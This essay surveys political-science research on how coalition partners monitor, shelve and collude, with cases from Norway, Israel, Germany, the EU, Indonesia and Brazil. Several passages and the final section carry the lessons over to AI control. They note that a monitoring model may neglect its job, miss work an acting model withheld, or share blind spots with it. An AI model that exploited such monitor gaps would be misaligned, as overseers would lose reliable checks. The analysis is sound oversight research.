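But good advice can also help a minister to drift. In the earlier example, the minister wants 0, the compromise is 2, and the minister thinks the partner party is equally likely to tolerate drift of 0.5 or 1.5, so he or she plays safe and proposes 1.5. If the deputy honestly explains how much the party will tolerate, the minister still proposes 1.5 when the limit is 0.5, but proposes 0.5 and gets it when the limit is 1.5. On average, drift doubles from 0.5 to 1. This can happen even if the deputy also reports everything to the party, because the party still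 wouldn't find it worthwhile to object.

A deputy who puts the party first would handle that conversation differently, perhaps by making the party sound stricter than it is. Many ministers who ask what a partner will accept only want to avoid a pointless argument. So whether advice supports or undermines monitoring depends on what the deputy reveals and what the minister does with it. The Norwegian survey covers neither. It shows that one person can both advise and monitor, which refutes the claim that every adviser is a lapdog, but it doesn't show that deputies monitor as well as they would if they didn't advise.

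Some of the survey's results suggest that the two jobs interfere with each other. Eight of the 20 deputies said that their party membership had led to their exclusion from some discussions, and eight said it had not. Exclusion was more common in the prime minister's office, where deputies focused more on monitoring and less on advice, than in ordinary ministries, where deputies ran their own policy areas and worked much like their colleagues. The numbers are small, and a prime minister's office handles more sensitive business than most ministries. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if ministers shared less with deputies who were obviously there to watch. If so, a deputy may have to be useful to the minister to see anything worth reporting.

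### Watching on the margins

Research on Israel has come closer to recording what deputies do with their time. *To be a junior minister*, a conference paper by Shpaizman, says most earlier work assumes that once a party has placed a rival junior minister, monitoring will follow. Shpaizman set out to test this assumption with data on every rival junior minister in Israel from 1981 to 2020, and with interviews, published calendars and the junior ministers' reports to parliamentary committees.

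In the preliminary findings, deputies from the party that had led the formation of the government had no specific area to run. Those from its partners usually did, often the area their party cared about most, and they concentrated on limiting the minister's power over it. Shpaizman suggests that such a post may be a stronger tool than researchers had thought, because it gives the party some control over the agenda as well as information. A party with its own person in charge of an area can stop the minister from shelving it. Such shelving is a form of gatekeeping that is otherwise hard to detect.

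A junior minister with an area to run can also drift from coalition policy. Shpaizman concludes that coalition partners should monitor junior ministers as well as ministers. A party that accepts a junior minister with this role has shifted some of the delegation problem from the minister to the junior minister, and it may have no one left to monitor the rest of the ministry.

*Reassessing the Role and the Benefits of Junior Ministers in Coalition Governments* (*Political Studies*, 2025) draws on coalition agreements and on interviews and calendars from Israel. It found that junior ministers made policy, helped the minister and represented the ministry in public. Rival junior ministers had the capacity and incentive to monitor the minister, but did so "only on the margins". Some didn't need to monitor more, while others concentrated on protecting their freedom to make policy in their own areas.

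Those two reasons have different implications for the partner party. If a deputy does little monitoring because the minister is keeping to the deal, or because parliament is already checking, the party loses nothing. If the deputy is busy defending one area of policy, the minister could be departing from the deal in other areas without anyone noticing. The deputy may prefer not to look, since a quarrel with the minister could threaten the area the deputy is defending. From outside, the two deputies look the same, because both hold the post and neither reports much.

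The Israeli and Norwegian results differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Norwegian deputies rated their own work, and following an issue was enough to count as monitoring. The Israeli researchers could also use calendars, which are harder to distort in hindsight but don't show what someone noticed in a meeting. Norway's deputies may really have monitored more, but we can't tell from this evidence.

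In both countries, though, deputies also had other work, and in Israel it often displaced the monitoring. A deputy can work in the ministry, have access to its papers and belong to a party that would gain from knowing about a breach, yet still spend the week on something else. The party has to check separately whether the deputy is monitoring the ministry, for instance by asking what the deputy has examined lately and comparing the answer with what the ministry has been doing. A company that builds a monitoring model into the acting model's daily work likewise has to check whether the model is monitoring.

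## What do checks from outside the ministry catch, and what do they miss?

A party that can't count on its deputy in a ministry can also watch the ministry from outside, and often has to. Martin and Vanberg point out in *Government Responsiveness, Legislative Institutions, and Unemployment Policy in Parliamentary Democracies*, an earlier version of their 2020 article, that a small party gets too few junior posts to cover every ministry its partners run. They add that a deputy who spots a slanted bill may be unable to write a better one.

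Coalition partners can check a ministry from outside by writing down what they agreed, questioning the minister in parliament, chairing the committee that handles the ministry's bills, or giving one of their own ministries a share of the work. Researchers know a good deal about where parties use these tools, but less about whether the tools change policy.

### How partners check from outside

Coalition partners can't learn what a ministry is doing from a written coalition agreement, but they can compare the ministry's bills with it. About 90 percent of the average agreement in Western Europe deals with policy, according to research that Chiru and De Winter (2021) cite in *The Allocation of Committee Chairs and the Oversight of Coalition Cabinets*. In the earlier example with two ministries, B could point out that the bill contains a 0 where the agreement has a 5, but it would still need a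 way to test the minister's excuse.

Members of parliament can check a ministry by putting formal questions to it. *Parliamentary questions as a control mechanism in coalition governments* (Höhmann and Sieberer, 2019) analyzes all those asked in the Bundestag, Germany's lower house, between 1980 and 2017. Governing parties sent many more questions to their partners' ministries on issues that both divided the coalition and mattered to voters. Opposition parties didn't show the same pattern, which suggests that governing parties weren't only trying to be seen talking about popular issues. Governing parties also didn't question their own ministers in this way. But a question only helps if the person asking knows roughly what to look for, and the ministry still writes the answer.

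Parliamentary committees are less dependent on the ministry. Bäck and colleagues note that these committees can hold hearings, call witnesses, invite outside experts and request documents. Committees that specialize in one area also build their own expertise over time. A partner party can try to make a committee more useful to it by having one of its members chair it. Political scientists call a chair who uses the post to watch a minister from another coalition party a shadow chair.

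*Shadowing Ministers*, a 2012 study of 19 mostly European democracies by Royce Carroll and Gary Cox, found that the more a minister's party disagreed with its coalition partners, the more likely one of them was to chair the committee overseeing that minister. Dong-Hun Kim and Gerhard Loewenberg had found the same in Germany in 2005, and Chiru and De Winter found it in a study of 11 Belgian cabinets between 1980 and 2018. The share of Belgian committees with such a "shadow chair" ranged from 18 to 60 percent, but that isn't strong evidence of deliberate monitoring. Belgian parties receive chairs in proportion to their size, and the largest party chooses first. In a coalition of four to six parties, many ministers would therefore face a chair from another party even if nobody planned it. Chance is a less likely explanation for the link with disagreement.

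Studies disagree about how much a committee's chair matters. Most chairs in Western Europe have modest formal powers. A Belgian chair decides when the committee meets and can delay or suspend a meeting, but a simple majority of members can overrule the chair's agenda. Chiru and De Winter describe work by David Fortunato and colleagues which found that committees scrutinized government bills more when the opposition held the chair, but not when a partner party did. They also describe a study of German state parliaments which found that committees were more likely to change a bill if the chair came from a partner party. Perhaps the chair adds little where the partner already has capable members on the committee, in which case the committee's own powers would matter more than who runs it.

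These checks all happen after the ministry has drafted its bill. Klüser's *Keeping tabs through collaboration* (2022) studies an earlier check, in which the coalition divides responsibility for one issue among ministries run by different parties. German government rules require ministries to cooperate on such issues, so each party's civil servants see the plans while they can still change them.

Unwanted sales calls became a nuisance in Germany during Merkel's first coalition with the Social Democrats, which governed from 2005 to 2009. The Social Democratic justice ministry announced a law against the calls in 2007. The Christian Democrats ran the consumer protection and economy ministries, which also had a stake in the law, and the parties disagreed about how far it should go. Their dispute delayed the law by a year, and parliament adopted it in 2009. The ministers from all three departments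 signed it.

To find out how common such sharing is, Klüser used the organization charts of 16 Danish, German and Dutch governments from 1995 to 2013. With the help of software, Klüser and three student coders sorted the more than 30,000 tasks in the charts into about 230 issues. For each issue, Klüser gave each pair of parties a score of 1 minus the difference between their shares of the tasks. In the category that covered sales calls, Christian Democratic ministries had seven of the 13 tasks and Social Democratic ministries had six, so the pair scored 1 − (7/13 − 6/13), or about 0.92.

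Most issues belonged almost entirely to one party. Disagreement between the parties made no difference to the score on issues that neither cared much about. On issues they cared a lot about, the predicted score was 0.27 for partners that agreed and 0.39 for partners that strongly disagreed. Sharing requires ministries to duplicate staff and spend time negotiating, so it makes sense that coalitions save it for issues that matter to them.

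The score works well for two parties but can mislead when there are three. In one Dutch government, Labour had about a sixth of the work on industrial policy, the liberal VVD had the rest, and a third party, D66, had none. Labour and the VVD, which shared the issue, scored only 0.33, while Labour and D66 scored 0.83 because their shares were both small. Klüser's data come from charts drawn up at the start of each government, so they can't show whether shared issues produced bills closer to the compromise.

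### Watching a minister abroad

When a minister negotiates at an international meeting, coalition partners at home may not see the proposals. The Council of the European Union, where national ministers negotiate European laws, meets in different formats for different policy areas, and each government usually sends the minister in charge of the area. Much of the discussion is private, and the other coalition parties depend heavily on what that minister tells them.

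Pit Rieger of the University of Zurich argues in *Monitoring Coalition Partners in the EU* that these parties can use the European Parliament to monitor their coalition partners. Its committees work on many of the same laws as the Council, so a party with a member on the right committee learns what is at stake and which alternatives are realistic. Most national parties have too few seats in the European Parliament to join every committee, so which ones they choose is informative. The average party had a member on 34 percent of the committees.

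Rieger examined committee appointments from 2004 to 2024. Parties that governed at home but had no minister in the relevant Council meetings were more likely to join a committee if their views were far from their coalition partners' and closer to those of the other governments in the Council. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure raised the chance of having a member on the committee by 3.5 percentage points. Rieger found no such effect for opposition parties, or for parties whose own minister attended.

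The effect was larger for rapporteurs, the members who steer a particular bill through the European Parliament. National parties won these posts about 7 percent of the time within their political group. If a party without a minister in the room disagreed completely with its coalition partners on the subject of a bill, the same increase raised its chance of getting the post by about 13 percentage points. Such disagreement was rare, and coalition politics made no significant difference to about 80 percent of rapporteur appointments.

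A rapporteur can influence the law directly, but a committee member who discovers that a minister is drifting can't amend what the minister says in the Council. The member can warn the party at home or look for allies among other governments, and a minister who expects this may be more careful. Rieger's data show where parties wanted someone to watch, but not how ministers behaved, which is hard to find out because of the Council's secrecy.

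### Do the checks replace or reinforce one another?

If one check made another unnecessary, a party could choose whichever was easiest for it. Kim and Loewenberg found some evidence for this in Germany between 1966 and 1998, when fewer ministers had a shadow chair as more had a watchdog junior minister. Klüser suggests that the Dutch habit of appointing watchdogs may explain why Dutch parties share responsibility for issues less often than Danish and German ones.

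Other checks are often used together. In *Complements or Substitutes*, Höhmann and Krauss (2022) found that German governing parties asked their partners more questions when the coalition agreement was more detailed. Each specific promise gives members of parliament something to ask about. In Belgium, ministers with a watchdog junior minister also tended to have a shadow chair, and researchers have found the same in Lithuania and Latvia. Carroll and Cox suggest that the junior minister might leak information about a bill to the committee chair, who would then delay it while the parties negotiate.

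Checks probably reinforce one another when they do different jobs. For example, a coalition agreement sets the standard, and partners can use parliamentary questions to find out whether the ministry is meeting it. If a junior minister and a committee chair both only gather information, they duplicate each other's work unless they divide it as Carroll and Cox describe. But two checks can appear together even if neither makes the other work better, because partners that distrust each other may use every check they can get.

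### Does policy change?

In their 2005 study of bills, Martin and Vanberg counted how many articles were changed. In later work, they tracked the generosity of unemployment benefits in 15 European democracies, mostly from the 1970s to the 2000s, to see whether the resulting policies were closer to the coalition compromise.

They used an index that combined how much of a worker's income the benefits replaced, how long they lasted, how many people they covered, how long someone had to work to qualify, and how long the first payment took to arrive. Governments decide all of these. Spending is a worse guide because it can rise while benefits become less generous, as it did in Britain in the early Thatcher years, when unemployment grew faster than the government cut benefits.

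Martin and Vanberg also scored each parliament's power to scrutinize ministers, using eight features. A parliament scored higher if it had many committees, if the committees were small and matched the ministries, and if they could demand witnesses and documents and rewrite bills themselves. It scored lower if the full chamber held a binding debate before the committee stage, or if ministers could declare bills urgent or block amendments. The Netherlands, Austria and Germany had the strongest parliaments on this measure, and France, Ireland and Britain the weakest.

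Martin and Vanberg then compared yearly changes in benefits with changes in the parties' election promises. Benefits followed the coalition in countries with strong parliaments, but mostly followed the minister in countries with weak ones. Suppose the coalition as a whole moves one unit to the right on economic policy while the minister's party stays where it is. Their estimates imply that the benefits index falls by about 0.19 that year if parliament is as strong as Germany's, but hardly changes, rising by about 0.02, if it is as weak as France's.

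Even in weak parliaments there was a limit to what the minister could do. Martin and Vanberg considered a minister whose party moved sharply to the left while the coalition as a whole moved to the right. With a French-style parliament, they predicted more generous benefits while the gap between the two was moderate. Once it had widened by about one unit, they no longer expected an increase. They suggest that partners in such systems may be able to stop a minister they strongly disagree with, but can't make the minister adopt the policy they prefer, because they would have to draft a workable alternative and get it through parliament.

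This is stronger evidence than a count of amendments because it concerns the policies themselves. It still doesn't prove that committee powers caused the difference, since countries don't acquire these powers at random. The Oxford political scientist Radoslaw Zubek found that parliaments tend to strengthen committees when the parties in government are deeply divided. So in countries with strong committees, the parties may already have been determined to hold each other to their agreements.

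### Reforms that never appear

Researchers can measure the level of benefits whatever a minister does, but issues on which a minister does nothing are much harder to study. Bäck and colleagues approached this problem by counting reforms.

They read more than 1,200 reports on nine Western European countries, mostly quarterly ones from the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research and advisory business. In them they found over 2,000 important economic and social reforms that coalition governments passed between 1985 and 2005. Each reform was a significant change to one policy setting, such as a higher retirement age or longer shop opening hours, so a single law could contain several. Vague announcements didn't count. Cabinets averaged 12.7 reforms in each of the two policy areas.

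Bäck and colleagues reasoned that a party has more to change when it takes over from one with very different views. After responsibility for German social policy passed from the Christian Democrats to the Social Democrats in 1998, the number of social reforms rose sharply. If ministers decide policy, the number of reforms should depend on how far the new minister's party is from the parties that ran the ministry over the previous four years. If the coalition decides jointly, the number should depend on how far the new coalition's average position is from the old one's.

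They then compared countries using an updated version of Martin and Vanberg's score for parliamentary scrutiny. The table shows how many extra reforms were associated with a one-unit change in each position.

| Change of one unit in | Weak scrutiny | Strong scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| The position of the minister's party | About 9 more | About none |
| The average position of the coalition | About 7 more | None, or fewer |

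Nine extra reforms is an increase of about 70 percent over the average. Where scrutiny was strong, the estimated effect was one fewer reform, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that ministers carried out their own party's program where parliament was weak, and that strong scrutiny prevented this.

Strong scrutiny could have had this effect in two ways. Partners might have used their committee powers to put their own reforms on the agenda, or ministers might have stopped proposing reforms they expected parliament to rewrite. The number in the bottom row shrank with stronger scrutiny, but it should have grown if partners had been adding reforms. Bäck and colleagues therefore infer that ministers were shelving contested matters, including some their partners wanted to act on.

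### Why better scrutiny can mean fewer bills

Martin and Vanberg's game shows why a minister might respond this way, if we also let the minister keep the existing law by introducing nothing. Suppose again that A's minister wants 0, B wants 6 and the compromise is 3. As before, B tolerates drift up to the cost of a challenge. Assume voters pay no attention to the proposal itself.

| Existing law | If a challenge costs B 3 | If a challenge costs B 1 |
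|---|---|---|
| 5 | The minister proposes 0, and it passes | The minister proposes 2, and it passes |
| 1 | The minister proposes 0, and it passes | The minister proposes nothing, and the law stays at 1 |

When a challenge costs 3, the minister can get 0 and always has a reason to legislate. When it costs 1, the lowest bill B will accept is 2. The minister gains from that if the current law is at 5, but not if it is at 1.

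Scrutiny helps B in both rows, but in the bottom row it only prevents the law from getting worse for B, and the compromise at 3 never becomes law. Lowering the cost of a challenge further would not solve this, because the better B is at correcting bills, the more often the minister does best by not introducing one. When a challenge costs 1, the minister shelves the issue if the existing law is anywhere between 0 and 2. When it costs nothing, that range widens to between 0 and 3.

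The results for weak parliaments make sense in the same way. Bäck and colleagues suggest that ministers there were willing to take up issues their partners cared about because they could shape the reform to suit themselves. If they had waited, a less friendly minister might have handled the issue later.

### How far the evidence for shelving goes

Bäck and colleagues had to infer what ministers had held back from a count of what governments passed, because they had no list of shelved bills. Other explanations for their results are possible. Strong committees may slow every reform, including those the whole coalition wants. The numbers in both rows of their table would then shrink even if no minister deliberately shelved anything.

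Counting reforms also leaves out their direction and size. If a committee turned a minister's steep benefit cut into a mild one, the count would stay the same. Partners could therefore have influenced policy a great deal in strong parliaments without raising the number in the bottom row. But the result is evidence against the idea that they regularly got extra reforms onto the agenda.

The inference also depends on what happens to a minister who loses publicly. Bäck and colleagues assume that the minister's party loses votes because it has visibly given up something it promised. In Martin and Vanberg's game, a bold bill can be worth introducing even if parliament rewrites it. Both can be true, since a minister may introduce a doomed bill on a prominent issue and quietly shelve a technical one that would bring no credit.

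Martin and Vanberg's results on benefits are some evidence against widespread shelving. In strong parliaments, benefits followed the coalition even when the minister's party had moved the other way. A minister who could shelve any proposal would have left benefits unchanged. But benefits may be a special case, since they were among the most contested economic issues of the period and hard to keep off the agenda unnoticed. Shelving is probably easier on issues that few people outside the ministry follow.

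### What might catch a withheld bill

Even with these doubts, the evidence that review catches bad proposals is stronger than the evidence that it brings out withheld ones. A monitoring model that checks finished work may also miss what an acting model could have done but didn't.

A detailed coalition agreement helps here because it lists bills that ought to appear. A partner can ask the ministry what has happened to each one. This works only for matters the parties foresaw, and the minister can still find an excuse for the delay.

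The partner then needs a way to act without the minister. Members of parliament can introduce bills themselves, but Bäck and colleagues doubt that they can draft extensive ones without the ministry's help. Committees with the right powers can add a missing reform to another bill if a suitable one comes along.

Shared responsibility may offer more, because the coalition partner then has its own civil servants already working on the issue. When Germany acted on sales calls, the Christian Democrats held the consumer protection ministry, but the Social Democratic justice ministry started the bill. If one party's ministry had been solely responsible for consumer protection, it could have chosen not to act.

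Sharing can also have the opposite effect. Klüser describes ministries that avoid long negotiations by leaving out anything another ministry might object to, and cabinets that refuse to take up proposals likely to cause a fight. Two parties with a stake in an issue then have two chances to keep it off the agenda.

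## When do coalition partners stop checking each other and collude?

Partners who notice each other's drift may also keep quiet about it, which harms the public. Coalitions have colluded in this way on a large scale in Indonesia, and arguably more mildly in many European budgets.

### A cabinet with everyone in it

Indonesia began its transition to democracy in 1998, when President Suharto resigned. At first voters elected the parliament, and a larger assembly that included its members chose the president. Slater (2009), in *Democracy yes, accountability no?*, describes the result as a party cartel, like companies that fix prices instead of competing. The parties competed in elections and colluded afterwards. Practically every significant party received cabinet seats when Abdurrahman Wahid became president in 1999, and again when Megawati Sukarnoputri took over in 2001. Slater mentions one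 exception, the Islamic party PKS, which Megawati left out. According to Kyoto Review's *Party Cartels in Indonesia*, the parties in Wahid's cabinet eventually held 436 of the 462 elected seats in the lower house.

Suppose a minister in a coalition cabinet learns that a partner's ministry is giving contracts to friends. In an ordinary coalition, the minister's party might gain by speaking up. Some of the partner's voters might switch to it, and if the opposition broke the story first, voters might blame both parties. In the Indonesian cartel, almost no opposition was left to break the story, and voters who wanted to punish the government could do little except vote for another party in it. A party that exposed its partner would have risked losing its own posts and prompting the partner to investigate its ministries.

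Slater's argument is mainly about voters, who have no real choice at an election if nobody has opposed the government beforehand. The effect on the parties' willingness to expose one another is an inference from that argument. Cabinet membership is easy to document, but what the members kept quiet about is much harder to establish.

The parties may have started sharing power to protect themselves as much as to profit. Slater and Simmons's *Coping by Colluding* compares Indonesia and Bolivia, which otherwise had little in common. In both countries, party leaders went through a chaotic transition to democracy without knowing who would end up in power, and they coped by sharing office across the main political divides. Informal norms and networks then kept the arrangement going.

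Indonesia's parties still impeached President Wahid in July 2001, amid accusations that he had mismanaged public funds. Kyoto Review adds that he had tried to concentrate power and had alienated important partners. Much the same parties then served under Megawati, so they seem to have been enforcing their cartel's terms more than protecting the public.

### What direct elections changed

In 2004 Indonesians elected their president directly for the first time, so candidates no longer needed the assembly's votes. Two of Megawati's senior ministers, Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono and Jusuf Kalla, left the cabinet to run against her without the backing of a major party, and won in a landslide. Megawati's party, PDI-P, went into opposition. Slater thinks Yudhoyono, who feared losing a rematch, governed with more urgency than Megawati had.

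But the new president soon rebuilt most of the cartel. The Islamic parties PKS and PPP accepted three ministries each, and Golkar, Suharto's former ruling party, took five posts after Kalla became its leader. Only PDI-P stayed out, and Slater called the result a "cartel minus one". He attributes PDI-P's absence to Megawati, who was spiteful enough to refuse and strong enough to defeat a revolt by members who wanted to join. In *Party Cartelization, Indonesian-Style* (2018), Slater concludes that opposition since 2004 has mostly arisen because power-sharing deals happened to fail. Presidents still found it useful to share power with any party that declared its support.

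They kept doing so. Joko Widodo, who became president in 2014, made his defeated challenger Prabowo Subianto defense minister, and by the end of Widodo's second term the governing parties held 525 of 575 legislative seats. When Prabowo became president in October 2024, the parties in his cabinet held 348 of 580 seats, or 60 percent. Two of the three parties outside the cabinet promised the government their full support, and the third, PDI-P, agreed to vote for its budget. Counting only the cabinet parties' seats can therefore make a broader bargain look like an ordinary majority.

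The pattern seems to have lasted. In July 2026 PDI-P was calling itself a "balancing force", while government parties complained that its stance was ambiguous (Lai 2026, *PDI-P reaffirms ‘balancing’ role amid scrutiny from ruling coalition*). That month a group of experts launched a shadow cabinet. Its members were frustrated with a House that showed little willingness to challenge the executive (Indra 2026, *'Foreign agents' of change*). By October, *Prabowo’s drive for stability turns House into rubber stamp* (Lai 2026) described a legislature that could no longer scrutinize the government properly. These are the judgments of journalists and critics, and they don't measure how much scrutiny has declined.

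Collusion has also limited what presidents can do. *Elite Collusion in Indonesia* (2025) argues that the political elite let Widodo expand the powers of the presidency but rejected his attempt to stay beyond the constitution's two-term limit. In its account, collusion both weakened Indonesian democracy and protected it from collapse. Other party leaders probably opposed a third term because it would have denied them the presidency or a say in who held it next, whereas they had less to lose from a weaker parliament.

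### Everyone pays for everyone's supporters

Parties in a European coalition rarely have such a comfortable arrangement, because they usually face a real opposition. They can still be lenient about each other's spending. Each party gets the credit for money that goes to its own supporters, while all taxpayers share the bill. Economists call this a common-pool problem. It also occurs when boats fish the same lake, since each keeps its whole catch but bears only part of the damage to the stock.

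*Short versus Long Coalitions* (Bawn and Rosenbluth, 2006) illustrates this with a society of five equal groups. Each group has a project, such as farm support, that benefits nobody else. A project of size x is worth x to its group and costs x², which all five groups share equally. A group that thinks only of itself wants a project of size 2.5. Beyond that size, its fifth of the added cost exceeds the added benefit.

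Three of the groups are always represented in government, but by a varying number of parties. A single party representing all three considers three-fifths of every project's cost, so it chooses smaller projects. If each group has its own party, each party runs its own policy area and considers only one-fifth of the cost. The payoffs below follow from the same assumptions, with each group receiving the benefit of its own project minus its share of the total cost.

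| Parties in government | Size of the three projects | Total cost | Payoff to each group in government | Payoff to each group outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, for all three groups | 0.83 each | 2.1 | 0.42 | −0.42 |
| Two, one for two groups and one for the third | 1.25, 1.25 and 2.5 | 9.4 | −0.63 for the larger party's groups, 0.63 for the smaller party's | −1.88 |
| Three, one for each group | 2.5 each | 18.8 | −1.25 | −3.75 |

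With three parties, even the groups in government are worse off than if the government had spent nothing. No party objects, because the party it blocked could retaliate. If party B blocked party A's project, B's supporters would save 1.25, but they would lose the same amount if A then blocked B's project, and the two parties would have quarrelled for no gain.

A joint cut to 0.83 would make all three parties' supporters better off. Bawn and Rosenbluth argue that multiparty governments don't make this cut because voters hold each party responsible mainly for the issues it cares about most. Farmers reward their party for farm support but give it little credit for restraining spending on other industries. So the partners are partly exploiting outsiders, but they are also failing to reach a bargain that would help their own voters, much as in the prisoner's dilemma.

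Bawn and Rosenbluth tested this idea with yearly data from 17 Western European countries between 1970 and 1998, controlling for unemployment, income, the government's ideology, the previous year's spending and other factors. Each extra party in government when the budget passed was associated with additional public spending of about 0.28 percent of GDP the next year. When they compared each country only with itself at other times, the figure rose to between 0.45 and 0.47 percent, or about $1.8 billion for a country with the sample's average GDP. Most of any increase also carried over into later years.

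Bawn and Rosenbluth found that the number of parties in parliament had no detectable effect on spending once they controlled for the number in government. This counts against the idea that spending rises because every party in the legislature gets a share.

Bawn and Rosenbluth note that higher spending may bring long-run benefits their model leaves out, so it isn't necessarily waste. The result also doesn't prove that partners were going easy on each other. *Time horizons matter* offers a different explanation, that coalitions don't expect to last as long as single-party governments. Blais, Kim and Foucault (2010) add that partners can veto one another's spending increases, at least when public finances are stable and the parties disagree about where the money should go.

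### Can a written deal hold spending down?

A coalition agreement could help if it fixed the parties' spending plans before any minister took office. When other researchers added information on agreements to Bawn and Rosenbluth's data, they found no such effect overall. The effect seemed to depend on whether the prime minister controlled the cabinet's agenda.

| | No comprehensive agreement | Comprehensive agreement |
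|---|---|---|
| **Weak prime minister** | Extra parties went with higher spending | Extra parties made no significant difference |
| **Strong prime minister** | Extra parties went with higher spending | The increase per party was typically about four times as large |

The bottom row is surprising. The researchers suggest that partners have little reason to show restraint if a powerful prime minister can interpret the agreement in his or her own party's favor. To stay in office, the prime minister may then buy their cooperation with more spending. In Denmark, Poul Nyrup Rasmussen's four-party government expanded the 1993 budget to fight unemployment, and had to offer its smaller partners concessions that expanded it further. Spending was lower under Rasmussen's later two-party governments, but the economy had also improved by then.

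The encouraging result in the top row is uncertain. Agreements seemed to remove the effect of extra parties under weak prime ministers, but in most calculations the difference between having an agreement and not having one was not statistically significant. Only 51 of the yearly observations combined a strong prime minister with a comprehensive agreement, though the difference under strong prime ministers was statistically significant.

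Rules that the coalition can't easily reinterpret may work better. Martin and Vanberg found in 2013 that laws limiting the size of the budget, or requiring anyone who proposes more spending to find savings elsewhere, greatly reduced and sometimes removed the pressure that extra coalition parties put on spending.

### Do partners expose corruption or cover for it?

Corruption should be a harder test than spending, since a minister who takes bribes has usually broken the law as well as the coalition bargain. A coalition may deter corruption because it puts people from rival parties close to the decisions, and any of them could blow the whistle. But it may also encourage corruption, because voters may find it hard to tell which party was responsible, so each party risks less by taking part or looking away.

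de Vega Alavedra (2015), in *Coalition governments and Corruption in Developed Democracies*, describes a divided literature. Work on how clearly voters can assign responsibility, including a 2007 study by Margit Tavits, implies that single-party governments should be cleaner. Other researchers blame the bargaining that coalitions require. On the other side, Arend Lijphart's comparison of democracies in 1999 found that perceived corruption was, if anything, lower under coalitions. De Vega Alavedra's own results favor coalitions too. People saw governments as less corrupt when they contained two or three parties, had a coalition agreement, or placed watchdog junior ministers in partners' ministries.

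These comparisons measure what people believe about corruption, which is a serious weakness here. A country may look worse when partners expose each other's bribes, because the public hears about more corruption, and may look clean when partners successfully cover for each other. We would expect a lower perceived-corruption score from both good checking and good collusion.

Poulsen (2021), in *Essays in Development and Labor Economics in Brazil*, presents better evidence from work with Carlos Varjão on Brazilian towns. The federal government chose towns by lottery and sent auditors to each for a few weeks to check receipts and bank statements and visit federally funded projects. Poulsen and Varjão could therefore count what the auditors found.

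One study examined what happens when a mayor faces more opponents on the town council, which typically has nine members. Because towns that elect many opponents probably differ from other towns in other ways, the study compared towns where parties outside the mayor's electoral alliance had narrowly won the last council seat with towns where those parties had narrowly missed it.

Under first-term mayors, one more opposition seat reduced corruption by 0.85 standard deviations, or about 1.35 corrupt spending items per audit. Most of the drop was in embezzlement. The effect on rigged bidding and inflated prices was small and uncertain, perhaps because a council can demand receipts more easily than it can recognize a fake bidder. The extra seat also raised the chance of a formal council investigation from about 11 to 17 percent.

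The exact size of the drop is uncertain. The estimate comes from only 244 audits and is larger than the average of 0.8 corrupt items in the wider sample, though towns near the dividing line may have started from a higher level. Other results are consistent with a drop. Doctors were more likely to be at work in public clinics, and under first-term mayors, infant deaths among mothers with little schooling fell by about 3.4 per 1,000 births.

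### Why the mayor's allies kept quiet

The Brazilian result is bad news about coalition partners, although it is sometimes taken as good news about checks and balances in general. The average mayor had support from almost two separate alliances of parties, so many of the councillors on the mayor's side came from partner parties. These councillors had the same legal powers as the opposition, but replacing one of them with an opponent reduced corruption, so they must have been using those powers less well.

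Poulsen and Varjão found a reason for this in the election results. Some towns received their audit reports before an election and others afterwards, more or less at random. Where a report showed serious corruption and a local AM radio station could spread the news, councillors allied with the mayor became about 10 percentage points less likely to win re-election. Opposition councillors' chances did not fall. An ally who exposed the mayor would therefore have risked his or her own seat.

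Allies could also stop others from investigating. A third of the council can request an investigation, but the council's president decides whether the request is specific enough and chooses who carries it out. In Rio de Janeiro, opposition councillors gathered enough support to request an investigation into contracts for the 2016 Olympics. The president, who belonged to the mayor's party, rejected the request as too broad. After a judge overruled that decision, the president gave four of the five places on the commission to members of the mayor's party.

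This may be why an extra opposition seat seemed to matter most when it gave the opposition a majority. In councils of nine, a fifth opposition seat raised the chance of an opposition president by 53 percentage points, while other seats made almost no difference. The estimates for corruption showed a similar pattern but were too imprecise to confirm it.

An opponent may also keep quiet. Poulsen reports anecdotes of councillors whom the mayor paid monthly to keep quiet, and of corrupt politicians who honored their deals even with political enemies. In Poulsen and Varjão's model, an ally keeps quiet without a bribe, and an opposition councillor takes a bribe if it is worth more than re-election.

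Having more opposition councillors had no detectable effect on corruption under second-term mayors, who couldn't run again. The councillors' findings apparently deterred mayors only when voters could respond by voting them out.

### When mutual checking survives

Coalition partners are most likely to keep checking each other when each can survive a scandal that disgraces another. Parties in most European coalitions run for election under their own names, so one can hope to gain from a partner's scandal. The Brazilian allies, by contrast, had tied themselves to a mayor, and Indonesian ministers had little reason to break away until direct elections gave them another route to the presidency. Even parties that run under separate names have a reason to help hide a partner's scandal if voters hold the whole government responsible for it.

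An opposition outside the bargain changes that calculation, because it may reveal what the partners have hidden and make them suffer for keeping quiet. It has to want something other than an invitation to join. PKS stayed out of Megawati's cabinet and then accepted three ministries from Yudhoyono, and a party that hopes for such an offer has reason to soften its criticism. The opposition also needs access to the facts, as Rio's councillors discovered. Slater's remedy for Indonesia was a limited coalition, with enough parties to govern and enough left outside to object. But he noted that voters could do little to bring this about, since the politicians who shared office decided who would be left out.

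Partners also tolerate more drift when others bear the harm. In the extended version of Martin and Vanberg's game, a partner that bears a fifth of the harm, like a group paying its share of someone else's project, tolerates five times as much drift as one that bears all of it. A partner that bears none has no reason to object. This helps explain why Indonesia's parties could resist a third term for Widodo while allowing so much else.

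It also limits what we can conclude from the research on bills and benefits. In that research, partners corrected one another on policies that divided them, where each stood to lose from the other's drift. We can't assume the same parties would watch as closely for theft from the public, because each would bear only a small part of the loss.

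## Do models from different developers differ in what they want and what they miss?

Coalition partners usually have a reason to watch each other, because they lose out when a partner departs from agreed policy and may win votes from a partner's scandal. A company that uses one AI model to check another might hope to get the same rivalry by buying the monitoring model from a different developer. The two developers compete for customers, and their models may have different aims and make different mistakes. An aim here is only a tendency, produced by training, to act in ways that favor some outcome. Models from competing developers can still have the same aims and miss the same faults.

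### Rival firms, but not necessarily rival models

Suppose OpenAI made the acting model that rewrote the payroll software, and Anthropic made the monitoring model. Anthropic might win customers if people learned that OpenAI's model cut corners. But competition between the firms doesn't by itself make the monitoring model serve that interest; its training would have to do that. Anthropic could profit from selling a reliable monitoring model that has no preference about which firm does well.

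A watchdog junior minister owes the post to the party, which can refuse to offer another. If the party loses votes because a partner broke the coalition deal, the junior minister may lose office too. A model doesn't lose a post when its developer loses a customer. In the extended version of Martin and Vanberg's game, h is the share of the drift that the watcher feels. The developer's h may be well above zero while its model's h is zero.

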